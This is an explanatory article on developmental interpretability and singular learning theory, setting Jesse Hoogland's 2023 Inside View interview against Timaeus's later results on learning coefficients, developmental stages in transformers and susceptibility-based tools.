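# Jesse Hoogland's 2023 Inside View interview on developmental interpretability, compared with Timaeus's later results

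## What Hoogland said in 2023, and the theory behind it

Developmental interpretability is an approach to understanding neural networks by studying how their internal structure forms during training. It differs in emphasis from mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers usually look for the parts of a trained network that carry out a given computation. Developmental interpretability grew out of singular learning theory (SLT), a theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many parameter settings compute the same function. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed SLT over about two decades.

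In the summer of 2023 Jesse Hoogland was a research assistant in David Krueger's lab in Cambridge. He had just helped to organise the first summit on SLT and AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Michaël Trazzi interviewed him for The Inside View, a podcast about existential risk from AI, in an episode that the podcast directory podm8 dates to 6 July. On 12 July, *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) set out the same ideas as a research agenda. Hoogland and his co-founders announced Timaeus, a research organisation to pursue that agenda, on 22 October, with a grant of $142,000. Because the interview came before Timaeus was announced, it contains expectations and none of the organisation's results.

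### Many settings, one function

Training a neural network adjusts numbers called parameters to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong the network's predictions are. The loss landscape is the surface formed by the loss over all possible parameter settings. In a well-behaved linear regression, each setting gives a different function, and the landscape is a bowl with one lowest point.

Neural networks are different because many settings of their parameters can compute the same function. Suppose a model multiplies its input x by u and then by v. The settings (2, 3) and (1, 6) both compute 6x, as does every other setting with uv = 6, so they all have the same loss. Large networks have a lot of this freedom. Many of them use ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones, and doubling the weights into such a unit while halving the weights out of it doesn't change the network's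 output.

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne and a co-author of the agenda, finds that kind of symmetry boring because it is present everywhere. He is interested instead in the fact that different solutions have different amounts of freedom, as he explained to Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. The two-parameter model shows this when the correct output is always zero. The perfect settings are then those with u = 0 or v = 0, which form two lines crossing at the origin. At most points on these lines, one can move along only one line without changing the function, but at the origin one can move along either, though not both at once. Points like this, where the set of solutions stops being smooth, are called singularities, and they give the theory its name.

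*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives a formal definition that follows Watanabe. A model is regular if different parameter settings always give different probability distributions and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the distribution changes when the parameters move slightly, is positive definite everywhere. A model that fails either condition is singular.

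### The local learning coefficient

In a regular model, half the number of parameters is a sensible measure of complexity. In a singular model, this measure is too high because some of the parameters have little or no effect. The local learning coefficient (LLC), called the RLCT in older texts, replaces it.

The definition starts from a solution w*, a local minimum of the loss, and a small ball of parameter settings around it. Choose a tolerance ε and measure the volume V(ε) of the settings in the ball whose loss exceeds that of w* by less than ε. As ε shrinks towards zero, the volume shrinks in proportion to a power of it:

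V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

The exponent λ is the LLC, and c is a constant. In some cases a power of −log ε multiplies the right-hand side, but this doesn't change λ. The three losses below can be worked out by hand, with the ball's radius set to 1.

| Loss | Settings with loss below ε | Volume | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | a disc of radius √ε | πε | 1 |
| (u + v)² | a strip along the line u = −v | about 2.8 √ε | 1/2 |
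| w⁴ | an interval from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4) | 2 ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |

The first loss belongs to a regular model with two parameters, so its LLC is 1, half the number of parameters, as in the classical count. The second loss depends only on the sum of u and v. As ε falls, the strip gets narrower but not shorter, so the two parameters count as one and the LLC is 1/2. More generally, Murfet told Filan, when the loss near a solution looks like a sum of squares, the LLC is half the number of squares. For example, a model with ten parameters and a loss made of eight squares has an LLC of 4.

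The LLC depends on more than the number of directions in which the parameters can move without raising the loss. The function w⁴ has a single minimum and no such direction, yet its LLC is half that of the ordinary bowl w² because its bottom is flatter. Cutting the tolerance by a factor of 10,000 cuts the volume by a factor of 10,000 for u² + v², 100 for (u + v)² and only 10 for w⁴. A low LLC therefore means that many nearby settings do almost equally well, and in that sense the solution is simple. Lau and colleagues also express this in terms of information: when the tolerance is small, halving it adds about λ bits to the information needed to specify the solution.

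Nobody can measure such volumes directly in a network with millions of parameters, so Lau and colleagues devised an estimate. A random sampler wanders through the settings near w*, drawn towards low loss and tethered so that it does not stray far. The estimate is

λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average loss along the walk − loss at w*)

where n is the number of data points and log is the natural logarithm, as it is throughout. If small disturbances barely raise the loss, the estimate is low. For the losses w² and w⁴, with the tether ignored, the formula gives exactly 1/2 and 1/4. Lau and colleagues checked it on deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, for which theory supplies the right answers, and found it accurate. They also trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with various settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all produced lower LLCs and better accuracy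 on new images, even where most of the training losses had fallen to nearly zero.

Researchers disagree about what the estimate captures in a large network. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* says that it reflects the geometry of a singularity only in very small models and a few highly symmetric ones.

### Why solutions change suddenly

A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all possible parameter settings, called the Bayesian posterior, rather than settling on one. Each new data point lowers the probability of the settings that predicted it badly. SLT describes how the posterior shifts as data accumulate.

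Take a region of the landscape around one solution, with loss L and learning coefficient λ. Here the loss has to be the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the data. After n data points each setting has a weight of e^(−nL), so settings with a loss more than roughly 1/n above the minimum have lost most of their weight. What counts is the volume of the remainder, which by the definition of the LLC is about (1/n)^λ. The region's total weight is then about e^(−nL) · n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy:

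F ≈ nL + λ log n

The region with the lowest free energy holds most of the probability. The first term penalises error and grows in proportion to the amount of data, while the second penalises complexity and grows only with the logarithm of that amount. A simple, less accurate solution can therefore have the advantage when there is little data, but a more accurate one overtakes it once there is enough.

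Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 2, and another has a loss of 0.05 and λ = 10. Their free energies are equal when 0.05n = 8 log n, at about n = 1,124. With 1,000 data points, the free energies are 113.8 for the simple solution and 119.1 for the complex one, so the simple one is about 190 times as probable. With 25% more data, or 1,250 points, they are 139.3 and 133.8, and the complex solution is about 230 times as probable.

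This is a phase transition in SLT's sense, a sudden shift of the posterior from one kind of solution to another. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, call the crossing point the critical sample size. Regular models lack this trade-off because every solution has the same λ, half the number of parameters, so the complexity term cancels out of any comparison. In the classical picture, the posterior narrows around the best setting.

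The approximation leaves out smaller terms, which can matter. If they added 5 to the complex solution's free energy, the crossing would move from 1,124 to about 1,240. Murfet conceded to Filan that the formula is exact only in the limit of unlimited data, and that theory alone therefore could not guarantee transitions even in toy systems. Researchers had to check for them by experiment.

### The three claims

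Hoogland began from the claim that networks learn through phase transitions. In the extracts that Trazzi published with the episode, he called these transitions the most interesting predictions of SLT and described them as sudden changes in the kinds of computation a model performs during training. Six days later, Hoogland and colleagues qualified the claim. Their working hypothesis was that networks learn enough through transitions to make them a good way of organising the study of networks, though they did not believe that networks learn everything this way.

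He himself cautioned that the theory is about Bayesian learning, whereas engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes the parameters in small steps that reduce the error on samples of data. In the worked example, a whole distribution shifts as the number of data points grows, while an SGD run is a single point that moves across the landscape step by step. Hoogland and colleagues admitted that physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition for an individual particle, which is what a training run resembles. They still conjectured that most of the abrupt changes researchers had reported during training, and had loosely called phase transitions, were phase transitions in SLT's sense, because the same landscape shapes both Bayesian learning and SGD.

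A common cause makes a connection plausible but not necessary. Chen and colleagues point out that the posterior can jump between two regions that are far apart or separated by a high barrier, while an SGD run may never get from one to the other. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who later reviewed the work of Hoogland and colleagues, wrote that SLT was missing two key pieces, an account of how Bayesian inference relates to SGD and an account of what makes neural networks special among singular models. Kosoy also doubted that transitions should be central, since SLT might explain how networks generalise to new data with or without them.

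Hoogland next claimed that following a network through training makes it easier to understand. He thought it intractable to work out everything inside a network from one moment in time. Researchers would learn where to look by watching the network acquire each concept or skill. Hoogland and colleagues compared this to developmental biology, which explains an organism through the key steps in its growth from an embryo. The argument assumes, as Hoogland said at the outset, that people can largely understand the inside of a neural network. He called the developmental route the only way to an exhaustive picture, but shortly afterwards said only that it might be much more tractable.

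This second claim does not depend on the first. Naomi Saphra had already proposed, without appealing to SLT, that researchers apply their methods to several checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) rather than only the last one. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged the precedent, and Hoogland said the main difference was the emphasis on phase transitions as SLT describes them. If most structure turned out to form gradually, that would weaken the case for the distinctive part of Hoogland's proposal but not for Saphra's.

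On safety, Hoogland claimed that the same methods could catch dangerous capabilities as they form. He wanted to know when a model first acquires such a capability, because later it might be "stuck and crystallized" and hard to remove. He also hoped that models would be unusually easy to steer during transitions, just as a tiny push can set the direction of a cooling magnet. When Trazzi asked whether a slight difference in the weights might likewise decide if a model became deceptive, Hoogland answered that this was speculative. His concrete example was the toy model of superposition, a tiny network that compresses data and settles into one of several possible arrangements at a transition.

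Hoogland and colleagues described a modest and an ambitious version of this goal. In the modest version, researchers would detect structural changes and trace them to a subset of the weights, so they would know when and where to apply other safety tools. In the ambitious version, they would either intervene to prevent dangerous capabilities or misaligned values from forming or abort the training run.

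John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought the case for the agenda was stronger than presented. He argued that a model changes slowly between transitions, so an observer can extrapolate, and that the transitions are where extrapolation gives no warning. But this is also a problem for the agenda, since a change that can't be extrapolated is hard to see coming. Mikhail Samin asked Hoogland and colleagues whether they expected to find the conditions for a transition before it happened. Murfet replied that in their limited experience the learning coefficient showed a transition under way earlier than the loss did, but that he did not know whether this was early enough to catch a structure as it starts to form.

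### The plan and its four ways to fail

In July 2023, Hoogland and colleagues planned to start with six months of sanity checks. They would assemble a library of phase transitions and analyse each with existing tools, starting with the toy model of superposition and then induction heads, components that help a language model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in a text. Next they would study networks, ranging from vision to code, in which researchers had already found structure. They would detect the transitions in each network, save checkpoints there, sort the weights by their role in each transition, apply mechanistic interpretability at each checkpoint and compare the results with the structures in the finished network. They expected to have a clear idea by the end of the six months of whether the approach was viable. They would then build new tools to get finer information about the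 structures forming in each transition.

They also listed the simplest ways in which the whole agenda could fail:

- Transitions could be too infrequent. Large structures such as induction heads might form in transitions while almost everything else develops gradually.
- They could be too frequent. If some part of the weights is nearly always in transition, and nobody can sort the important changes from the rest, looking at transitions simplifies nothing.
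- They could be too large. A transition that involves most of the model forces researchers to interpret the whole network again each time.
- They could be too isolated. Researchers might understand many separate structures and still have no way to combine them into an account of the final model.

Hoogland and colleagues argued against only one of the four possibilities, that transitions are too large. As evidence that learning is fairly local, they noted that models can perform very well when trained only within a small subspace of their parameters, and that engineers can often prune much of a trained network. They offered no evidence on the other three possibilities and said only that their confidence varied.

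The frequency of transitions bears on the claim that networks learn through them, and their size and isolation bear on the claim that following training makes networks easier to understand. None of the four tests concerns safety directly, and a network could pass them all and still acquire a dangerous capability without any transition that a researcher would recognise in time. The list also omits the gap between Bayesian learning and SGD, although the agenda elsewhere treats it as a central open question. Hoogland and colleagues did not attach numbers to the conditions, so deciding when transitions are too rare remains a matter of judgement.

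When the founders announced Timaeus in October, a little over halfway through the six months, the strongest critique they knew of was still that nobody could say how common phase transitions were in training, or whether they were a good target for alignment work.

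## Do neural networks learn through phase transitions?

The answer depends on what "phase transition" means. When Timaeus announced itself in October 2023, a commenter asked whether anyone had established that phase transitions occur in networks larger than toy models, and wished people would specify whether they meant an S-shaped loss curve or something more precise.

An S-shaped loss curve, which stays nearly level, falls steeply and then levels off, can arise without competition between solutions. In the model that multiplies its input by u and then by v, the loss is ½(1 − uv)² if the correct product is 1. If u and v start small and equal, neither changes much at first because each changes at a rate proportional to the other. With very small steps, the product p = uv grows at the rate 2p(1 − p). It takes 3.5 units of time to grow from 0.0001 to 0.1, but only another 2.2 to reach 0.9. The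 commenter suspected that induction heads, which also depend on several parts working together, produce S-shaped curves for a similar reason.

Chen and colleagues define two stricter senses of "phase transition". In a dynamical transition, an SGD run moves from near one critical point of the loss (a parameter setting where the loss surface is level in every direction) to near another, without coming near a third on the way. A Bayesian transition is the shift in the posterior that SLT predicts as data accumulate. The example with u and v is a dynamical transition, since the run starts near the critical point at u = v = 0. The further claim that a Bayesian transition underlies the dynamical one is distinctive to SLT. One of the researchers replied to the commenter that nobody had yet established Bayesian transitions outside toy networks, but that one could be reasonably confident they exist.

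### The toy model of superposition

Chen and colleagues looked for both kinds of transition in the toy model of superposition. They had mostly finished this work before Timaeus existed. The network compresses six inputs, only one of which is active at a time, into two numbers and then tries to reconstruct them. Each input has two weights, which one can draw as an arrow in the plane. At the critical points that matter here, the arrows' tips form regular polygons.

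A pentagon represents five of the six inputs and has a loss of 0.069 and an LLC of 7. A hexagon represents all six and has a loss of 0.048 and an LLC of 8.5. The hexagon's LLC is higher because the sixth arrow's two coordinates and one further parameter are no longer free to vary, and each adds 0.5. Chen and colleagues calculated from these values that the posterior should move from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 data points. They then sampled the posterior for ten datasets at each size and saw the shift between 600 and 700. This is good evidence that the Bayesian posterior goes through phase transitions, especially as they had derived the LLCs exactly instead of estimating them.

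For the other half, Chen and colleagues trained the network by SGD on 1,000 data points, starting near a four-sided arrangement so that the run would pass through several critical points. They also started 400 runs from random samples of the posterior. The loss plateaued at the values of the known critical points. When it dropped from one plateau to the next, the estimated LLC rose, a pattern they call "opposing staircases".

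However, Chen and colleagues never saw SGD go from the pentagon to the hexagon in their runs, although this was the transition on which theory and sampling agreed most clearly. They proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which says that when a training run moves from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same move at some dataset size, but the reverse need not hold. Their analysis supported this for all but two of the transitions they observed in training, and was inconclusive for those two.

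### From transitions to stages

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies two transformers, the type of network behind current language models. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters. The other, with about 50,000 parameters, was trained to predict numbers from a linear rule that it had to infer from earlier examples in the same sequence. The researchers estimated the LLC throughout training and smoothed the resulting curve. They drew a boundary wherever the curve briefly levelled off, and called the period between two boundaries a developmental stage. Each model went through five stages.

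| Model | Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from the current token alone |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Learns common short sequences and starts to use position |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Forms heads that attend to the previous token, the first half of the induction circuit |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads and begins to learn from the context |
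| Language | after 17,000 | None found |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the examples |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs, while many normalisation weights fall to zero |
| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | The same collapse spreads to earlier layers |
| Regression | after 320,000 | None found |

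Separate measurements of structure or behaviour changed in eight of the ten stages, and training from other random starting points gave similar divisions. Smoothing alone is therefore unlikely to explain the boundaries. The evidence is still correlational, and Hoogland, Wang and colleagues left establishing a causal connection to future work. The title of a revised version included the word "drives", which was later changed to "and".

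The boundaries between stages are also less clean than the table suggests. The heads of the induction circuit began to connect in the language model's second stage, before the model's outputs or attention patterns showed any sign of the circuit. In three of the stages the LLC fell, so the model became simpler, whereas in the standard account the LLC rises as the loss falls. A lower LLC at the same loss would also reduce the free energy, but Hoogland, Wang and colleagues consider a full explanation of these stages an open problem.

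Some stages were very long. The regression model's fourth stage took 194,000 steps, about 60% of training up to that point. In its first progress report, in February 2024, Timaeus wrote that the transitions were consistent with Bayesian phase transitions but "not necessarily fast when measured in SGD steps". Its researchers had therefore begun to speak of developmental stages, a term borrowed from developmental biology.

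This substantial revision kept the idea that a network passes through a series of qualitatively different solutions, and that the LLC can show where one ends and the next begins. It dropped the claim that these changes are sudden, which Hoogland had emphasised in the interview. It also weakened one of the reasons for studying transitions. In the 2023 agenda, Hoogland and colleagues had argued that phase transitions are easy to find because large-scale measurements diverge at them, but a change spread over 194,000 steps need not stand out in that way. The revised claim is also harder to refute, since a stage can be any length.

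*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, from October 2025, still uses the older term "phase transitions". It describes learning as a succession of them and predicts that the influence of a training example peaks at these transitions.

The agenda's first failure condition was that transitions might be too infrequent. In February 2024, Timaeus reported that it now expected enough important structure to form in discrete stages for the approach to be viable. The two transformers partly support this, since the induction circuit and several simpler strategies appeared in identifiable stages. But the stages are defined to cover all of training, so anything a model learns must fall into one of them. A proper test would count how many structures appear as distinct changes of their own, which nobody has done. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues expected only large-scale changes, such as the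 start of learning from context, to show up in the LLC of the whole model.

Transitions at this level have not proved too frequent to study one by one, since there are only five stages. But that number depends on the method of measurement. Smoothing removes small fluctuations, and measuring only one part of the network could reveal many more changes. The researchers also expected changes in larger models to be more gradual, which would make the boundaries between stages harder to place.

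### When a simple solution gives way

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) examines whether the tradeoff between loss and complexity could explain which solution a transformer adopts. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues trained models with 2.65 million parameters on sequences of 16 examples, each sequence following one of M linear rules. A model can do well by memorising the M rules and identifying which one applies, or by using ridge regression, a standard method that also works for rules that were not in the training data. For any finite M, memorising gives the lower loss on the training distribution, though the advantage shrinks as M grows.

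With few rules, the models went straight to memorising. With 362 or more, they approached ridge regression and stayed near it. Between 16 and 128 rules, they first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, so their performance on unfamiliar rules improved and later got worse. The free energy formula accounts for this pattern if memorising becomes more complex as the number of rules grows. With few rules, memorising is simpler and more accurate. With an intermediate number, it is more accurate but more complex, so it should replace ridge regression only later in training.

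The LLC estimates broadly agreed. The memorising models' LLC rose with M and passed that of ridge regression at about the point where the temporary solution began to appear. Unexpectedly, it stopped rising for models with more than 32 rules, which may mean that those models had memorised the rules only approximately.

The theory fits less well at the top of the range. In Bayesian learning, any advantage in accuracy eventually outweighs a difference in complexity, so ridge regression should always give way in the end, but above the threshold it never did. Carroll and colleagues list limited capacity, too little training, a lost ability to adapt, and a real difference between Bayesian learning and SGD as possible reasons, but could not decide between them. They concluded that some still unknown principle, similar to the Bayesian one, governs training.

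In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. They proved a version of the free energy formula that replaces loss with regret, the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best possible one. The proof covers settings where actions have predictable results, but not settings with random results in general. They used the formula to predict that regret would fall in sudden steps and that the LLC would rise at each step.

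In the test, a mouse looked for cheese in an 11 × 11 grid. The cheese was always in the top-left corner in 40% of the episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. In the first phase of training, the mouse moved up or left at random. In the second, it headed for the corner, collecting the cheese if it lay on a suitable route, and in the third it went directly to the cheese. Across 25 models, the mean LLC was 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. The shifts between phases were quick compared with the plateaus, so the original picture of abrupt transitions held up well here.

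The researchers chose these settings because they gave the most runs with two transitions. Under some other settings, the agent skipped the middle phase. During the third phase, the LLC drifted down in every run although the agent's behaviour barely changed, so the LLC can also change without a transition. Elliott and colleagues call the link between SLT and stages in SGD training conjectural. Timaeus had sounded more confident in its review of 2024, which counted learning in stages among the basic predictions of SLT that its research had verified.

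### Does SGD behave like a Bayesian learner?

*You Are What You Eat*, a 2025 position paper on how training data shape a model's structure, concedes that SGD does not necessarily find the parameters that the posterior makes most probable. One way to connect the two is to show that SGD itself samples from something like a posterior, and *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives the usual argument. SGD computes each step from a sample of the data, so each step contains random noise. If the steps and samples are small and the noise varies only slowly as the parameters move, SGD approximately samples from a tempered posterior, in which the data are weighted more or less heavily than under Bayes' rule.

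The condition on the noise fails in at least one well-understood case. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) gives an exact formula for the noise in networks that only multiply by matrices. These networks learn the components of their target at different speeds, the largest first. The noise along a component peaks before the network has fully learned it and then falls to zero, so the noise changes most during learning. But the noise mainly affects how long each transition takes and doesn't change the order of learning. The sequence of solutions in these networks therefore seems to come from the landscape and not from Bayesian sampling. That fits the 2023 argument that both kinds of learning have a common cause, but it gives no reason to expect their transitions to match one for one.

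*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) models SGD as diffusion through a porous material, where some places are harder to reach than others. It finds that late in training, SGD settles locally into a tempered posterior, adjusted for which parameter settings it can reach, and supports this with experiments on several models and datasets. The result describes where a run settles within a region and doesn't address how it moves between regions, which is what the claim about transitions concerns.

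*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) studies how parameters move among settings that already have minimal loss. It shows that in a version of SGD with extra random noise, the noise pulls the parameters towards more singular regions, and the pull strengthens as they get closer. This is one way a local search could come to prefer singular solutions. The proof requires the loss to be analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. ReLU networks do not satisfy this and would need a separate theory.

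### What the critics dispute

Joar Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, did not regard the difference between SGD and Bayesian learning as a serious problem, because experiments had found their results to be similar. Skalse instead disputed the claim that SLT explains generalisation. A network can often fit randomly labelled data, so it could also fit its real training data in ways that fail on new data. An explanation of generalisation has to account for why the network usually finds a function that works on new data.

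Skalse argued that solutions with a low LLC, which the posterior favours, need not be simple functions. The LLC measures how easily the parameters can vary, and Skalse pointed out that this depends on how the model encodes its functions. The counterexample was a model with 15 parameters that represents polynomials up to the fourth power. Each coefficient is a product of parameters, with more factors for higher powers. According to Skalse, this lets the parameters vary more freely for complicated polynomials than for simple ones, so the posterior favours the wrong solutions even though the model satisfies the assumptions of SLT.

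In the comments, Murfet was unsure whether this example worked but agreed that one could build such a model. He thought SLT came close to explaining how a model with more parameters than it seems to need can generalise at all, but he accepted that it had no deep explanation of why neural networks in particular do so on real data. He saw SLT's value instead in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure. Skalse agreed that it would probably be useful for those, so the criticism does little to weaken Hoogland's first claim.

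Another commenter disagreed with Skalse about SGD, pointing out that networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorise the answers even when a general solution is available. Skalse replied that a Bayesian learner would also memorise some of the time, and asked whether the observed frequency differed from the predicted one. Nobody in the exchange knew, although comparing the two frequencies would have been a direct test.

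Kosoy's priorities are the reverse of Murfet's. In a review of the 2023 agenda, Kosoy put generalisation at the centre because researchers need to know when an alignment method will carry over to new circumstances. Kosoy found two pieces missing from SLT. The first, an explanation of what makes neural networks special, is essentially Murfet's unanswered question. The second is a link to SGD, for which Kosoy suggested replacing ideal Bayesian inference with a practical algorithm that approaches it over time. Some geometric quantity might then determine how long the algorithm takes, much as the learning coefficient determines how much data a Bayesian learner needs. The work of 2025 and 2026 has made some progress on this link but has not produced a general account of when SGD moves between solutions.

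Dmitry Vaintrob raises a different doubt in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, which would remain even if SGD were perfectly Bayesian. The free energy formula is exact in the limit of unlimited data, but that limit assumes a fixed number of parameters. In the worst case, the amount of data needed to guarantee the formula grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters, which is large in real networks. Vaintrob concedes that worst cases often do not arise in practice, but gives examples where he thinks the formula fails. One is a network learning modular addition, where a different theory correctly predicts the free energy. The quantity corresponding to the LLC in that theory is irrational, whereas an LLC is always rational, and it comes from the combined behaviour of many neurons instead of a singularity.

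Vaintrob admires the experiments and expects many of the measurements to remain useful, because free energy and related quantities are meaningful in statistical physics whether or not singularities dominate. On this view, the developmental stages could be real without being phase transitions in SLT's sense.

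## Does following training make a network easier to understand?

Hoogland's second claim was that working out a network's whole structure from a single snapshot is intractable, and that watching the structure form would show researchers where to look. Timaeus's later tools are relevant to both points because some require a series of checkpoints and others work on a single finished model.

### How researchers estimate the LLC

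These tools all rest on the random walk that Lau and colleagues use to estimate the LLC, which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Researchers start from a copy of the trained parameters w* and repeat four steps:

1. Measure the slope of the loss on a small batch of data and move the parameters slightly downhill.
2. Pull them slightly back towards w*.
3. Add a small random number to each parameter.
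4. Record the loss.

After a few hundred rounds, they average the recorded losses, subtract the loss at w* and multiply the result by a constant. If u is the displacement from w*, each round changes it as follows:

u → u − (η/2)(a∇L + γu) + √η · ξ

Here η is the step size, ∇L is the slope of the loss, γ is the strength of the pull towards w*, and ξ is random noise with a variance of 1. The constant a, usually n / log n, also multiplies the final average.

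*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) calculates the estimate for a perfectly bowl-shaped loss. A direction with curvature μ adds ½ · aμ/(aμ + γ) to the estimate. With a = 636 and γ = 100, a steep direction with curvature 10 adds 0.49, while a nearly flat one with curvature 0.01 adds 0.03. The estimate is therefore roughly half the number of directions in which the data constrain the parameters.

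The procedure assumes that w* is a local minimum. That is unlikely in the middle of training, so the usual estimate is least reliable during the period that developmental interpretability studies. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) shows that when a checkpoint lies on a slope instead, the walk drifts downhill, the average loss falls below the loss at w*, and the estimate becomes negative, which a true LLC can't be. Cai proposes measuring how much the loss varies along the walk, which requires no baseline, and subtracting the variation that comes from using small batches. In one test on small image classifiers, this batch noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected figure at one checkpoint. The correction revealed a dip and recovery during training that the noise had hidden.

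### From the whole model to single heads

An LLC for a whole model can show that something changed but not where. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) narrowed the measurement by varying only one component's weights, by measuring the loss on a chosen kind of data, such as computer code, or by doing both.

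They applied this refined LLC to the 3-million-parameter language model in which Timaeus had found five developmental stages. The model has two layers, each with eight attention heads, which are components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Over training, the heads' LLC curves separated into groups, and an automatic clustering of the curves matched the heads' functions. Heads that followed a simple rule, such as continuing a repeated pattern, ended with lower LLCs than heads that had memorised many multigrams (common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps).

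The two induction heads had nearly the same LLC at the end of training, but one had a clearly higher LLC when measured on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head specialised in patterns common in code. When they disabled it, the predictions that worsened most did tend to involve punctuation and special characters.

The refined LLC also led Wang and colleagues to a previously undescribed circuit. To estimate how much information each head held about simple multigrams, they measured the LLC on text generated by a one-layer model, which can learn only simple multigrams. From about the third stage, this information declined in every head relative to the head's total. Surprisingly, the decline was especially large in some first-layer heads that still worked mainly on multigrams. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads were shifting from simple multigrams to supporting second-layer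 heads with more complex ones.

They tested this on a second-layer head that closes brackets. Disrupting only the signals it received from the first-layer multigram heads made the model worse at closing nested brackets, and this effect appeared in training when they expected the change of role. For brackets without nesting, the effect was small by the end of training. They also saw individual multigrams move between layers. Early on, a first-layer head predicted "ago" in phrases such as "years ago", and by the end a second-layer head did.

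This is the best evidence for Hoogland's claim that development shows where to look. Wang and colleagues report that they could not have grouped the heads confidently from the heads' final LLCs alone. But they checked the groups against labels they had obtained largely by studying the finished model with other methods, so telling the heads apart did not require the training history. The multigram circuit is a stronger case because a change during training prompted the search for it, though researchers might still have found it in the finished model. Hoogland told Filan, in *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, that "we still don't fully understand this model".

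### Tools for a finished model

In the same interview, from late 2024, Hoogland separated two questions that Filan had thought almost synonymous. The first is how the geometry around a model changes during training, which Hoogland called developmental interpretability. The second is how the geometry around a single snapshot of the model changes with the data used to measure the loss. Timaeus's next tools mostly addressed the second question.

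Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, introduced susceptibilities, which measure how strongly a component responds to a small change in the data distribution. Measuring this directly would mean changing the data and sampling again. Baker and colleagues proved that one can calculate it from samples around the original model:

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

Here φ is the rise in loss when only the component's weights vary, and ΔL is how much the new data change the loss. The covariance is positive if the two tend to rise together along the random walk. Suppose that when changes to a head's weights raise the overall loss, they also tend to make the network less likely to predict a closing bracket in the right place. Counting that bracket more heavily in the data then produces a negative susceptibility, and Baker and colleagues infer that the head helps to predict the bracket. A positive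 susceptibility suggests that the head suppresses it.

They applied the method to a single checkpoint of the same 3-million-parameter model, and it separated the induction heads from the multigram heads. They already knew from earlier work that these groups existed, so the result only tested the method. Still, the method used just one checkpoint, whereas Wang and colleagues had relied on curves from the whole of training to make the same distinction.

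In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) used susceptibilities to search for structure without specifying it in advance. They studied Pythia-14M, an open language model with 14 million parameters. They calculated how each attention head responded to 780,000 tokens in context and looked for groups of tokens with similar responses. In their theory, a token's susceptibility is a weighted sum of the model's responses to patterns in the data, and the weights depend only on the data. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have similar susceptibilities.

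The search found 510 clusters. Asterisks used for multiplication fell into different clusters from those used for formatting text, while several letters used as variables after a multiplication sign shared a cluster. Gordon and colleagues examined 30 random clusters, and in most of them more than 90% of the members fit a single theme.

They also compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, a standard tool that breaks a finished model's internal activity into simpler parts. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) matched a feature. The agreement is encouraging because the two methods work differently, but the features came from a larger model, Pythia-70M. The comparison also does not show whether the unmatched clusters are new discoveries or mistakes.

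The training history was not needed to find any of the 510 clusters. In 2025, Timaeus researchers also followed susceptibilities through training. According to Gordon and colleagues, they found that the responses to particular patterns start small and then grow quickly. But this work extended a method that does not need the history. In its review of 2024, Timaeus called the developmental perspective central to its research but acknowledged that interpretability based on SLT need not be developmental. The summary of Hoogland's September 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, describes the aim of interpretability as understanding AI behaviour after training.

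### Larger models

In February 2024, Timaeus aimed to analyse GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with developmental tools by the end of the year. In its review of that year, Timaeus reported LLC estimates for models with billions of parameters, whereas the largest GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion. The review did not describe an analysis of GPT-2, and the detailed results on internal structure still came from small transformers. Sampling took less compute than feared, and a few hundred samples were often enough even for large models.

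The target for 2025 was models with tens of billions of parameters, possibly hundreds of billions. The published work that Ji and colleagues survey falls short of that. Its largest models are a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and a reward model, which scores another model's answers, with 9 billion.

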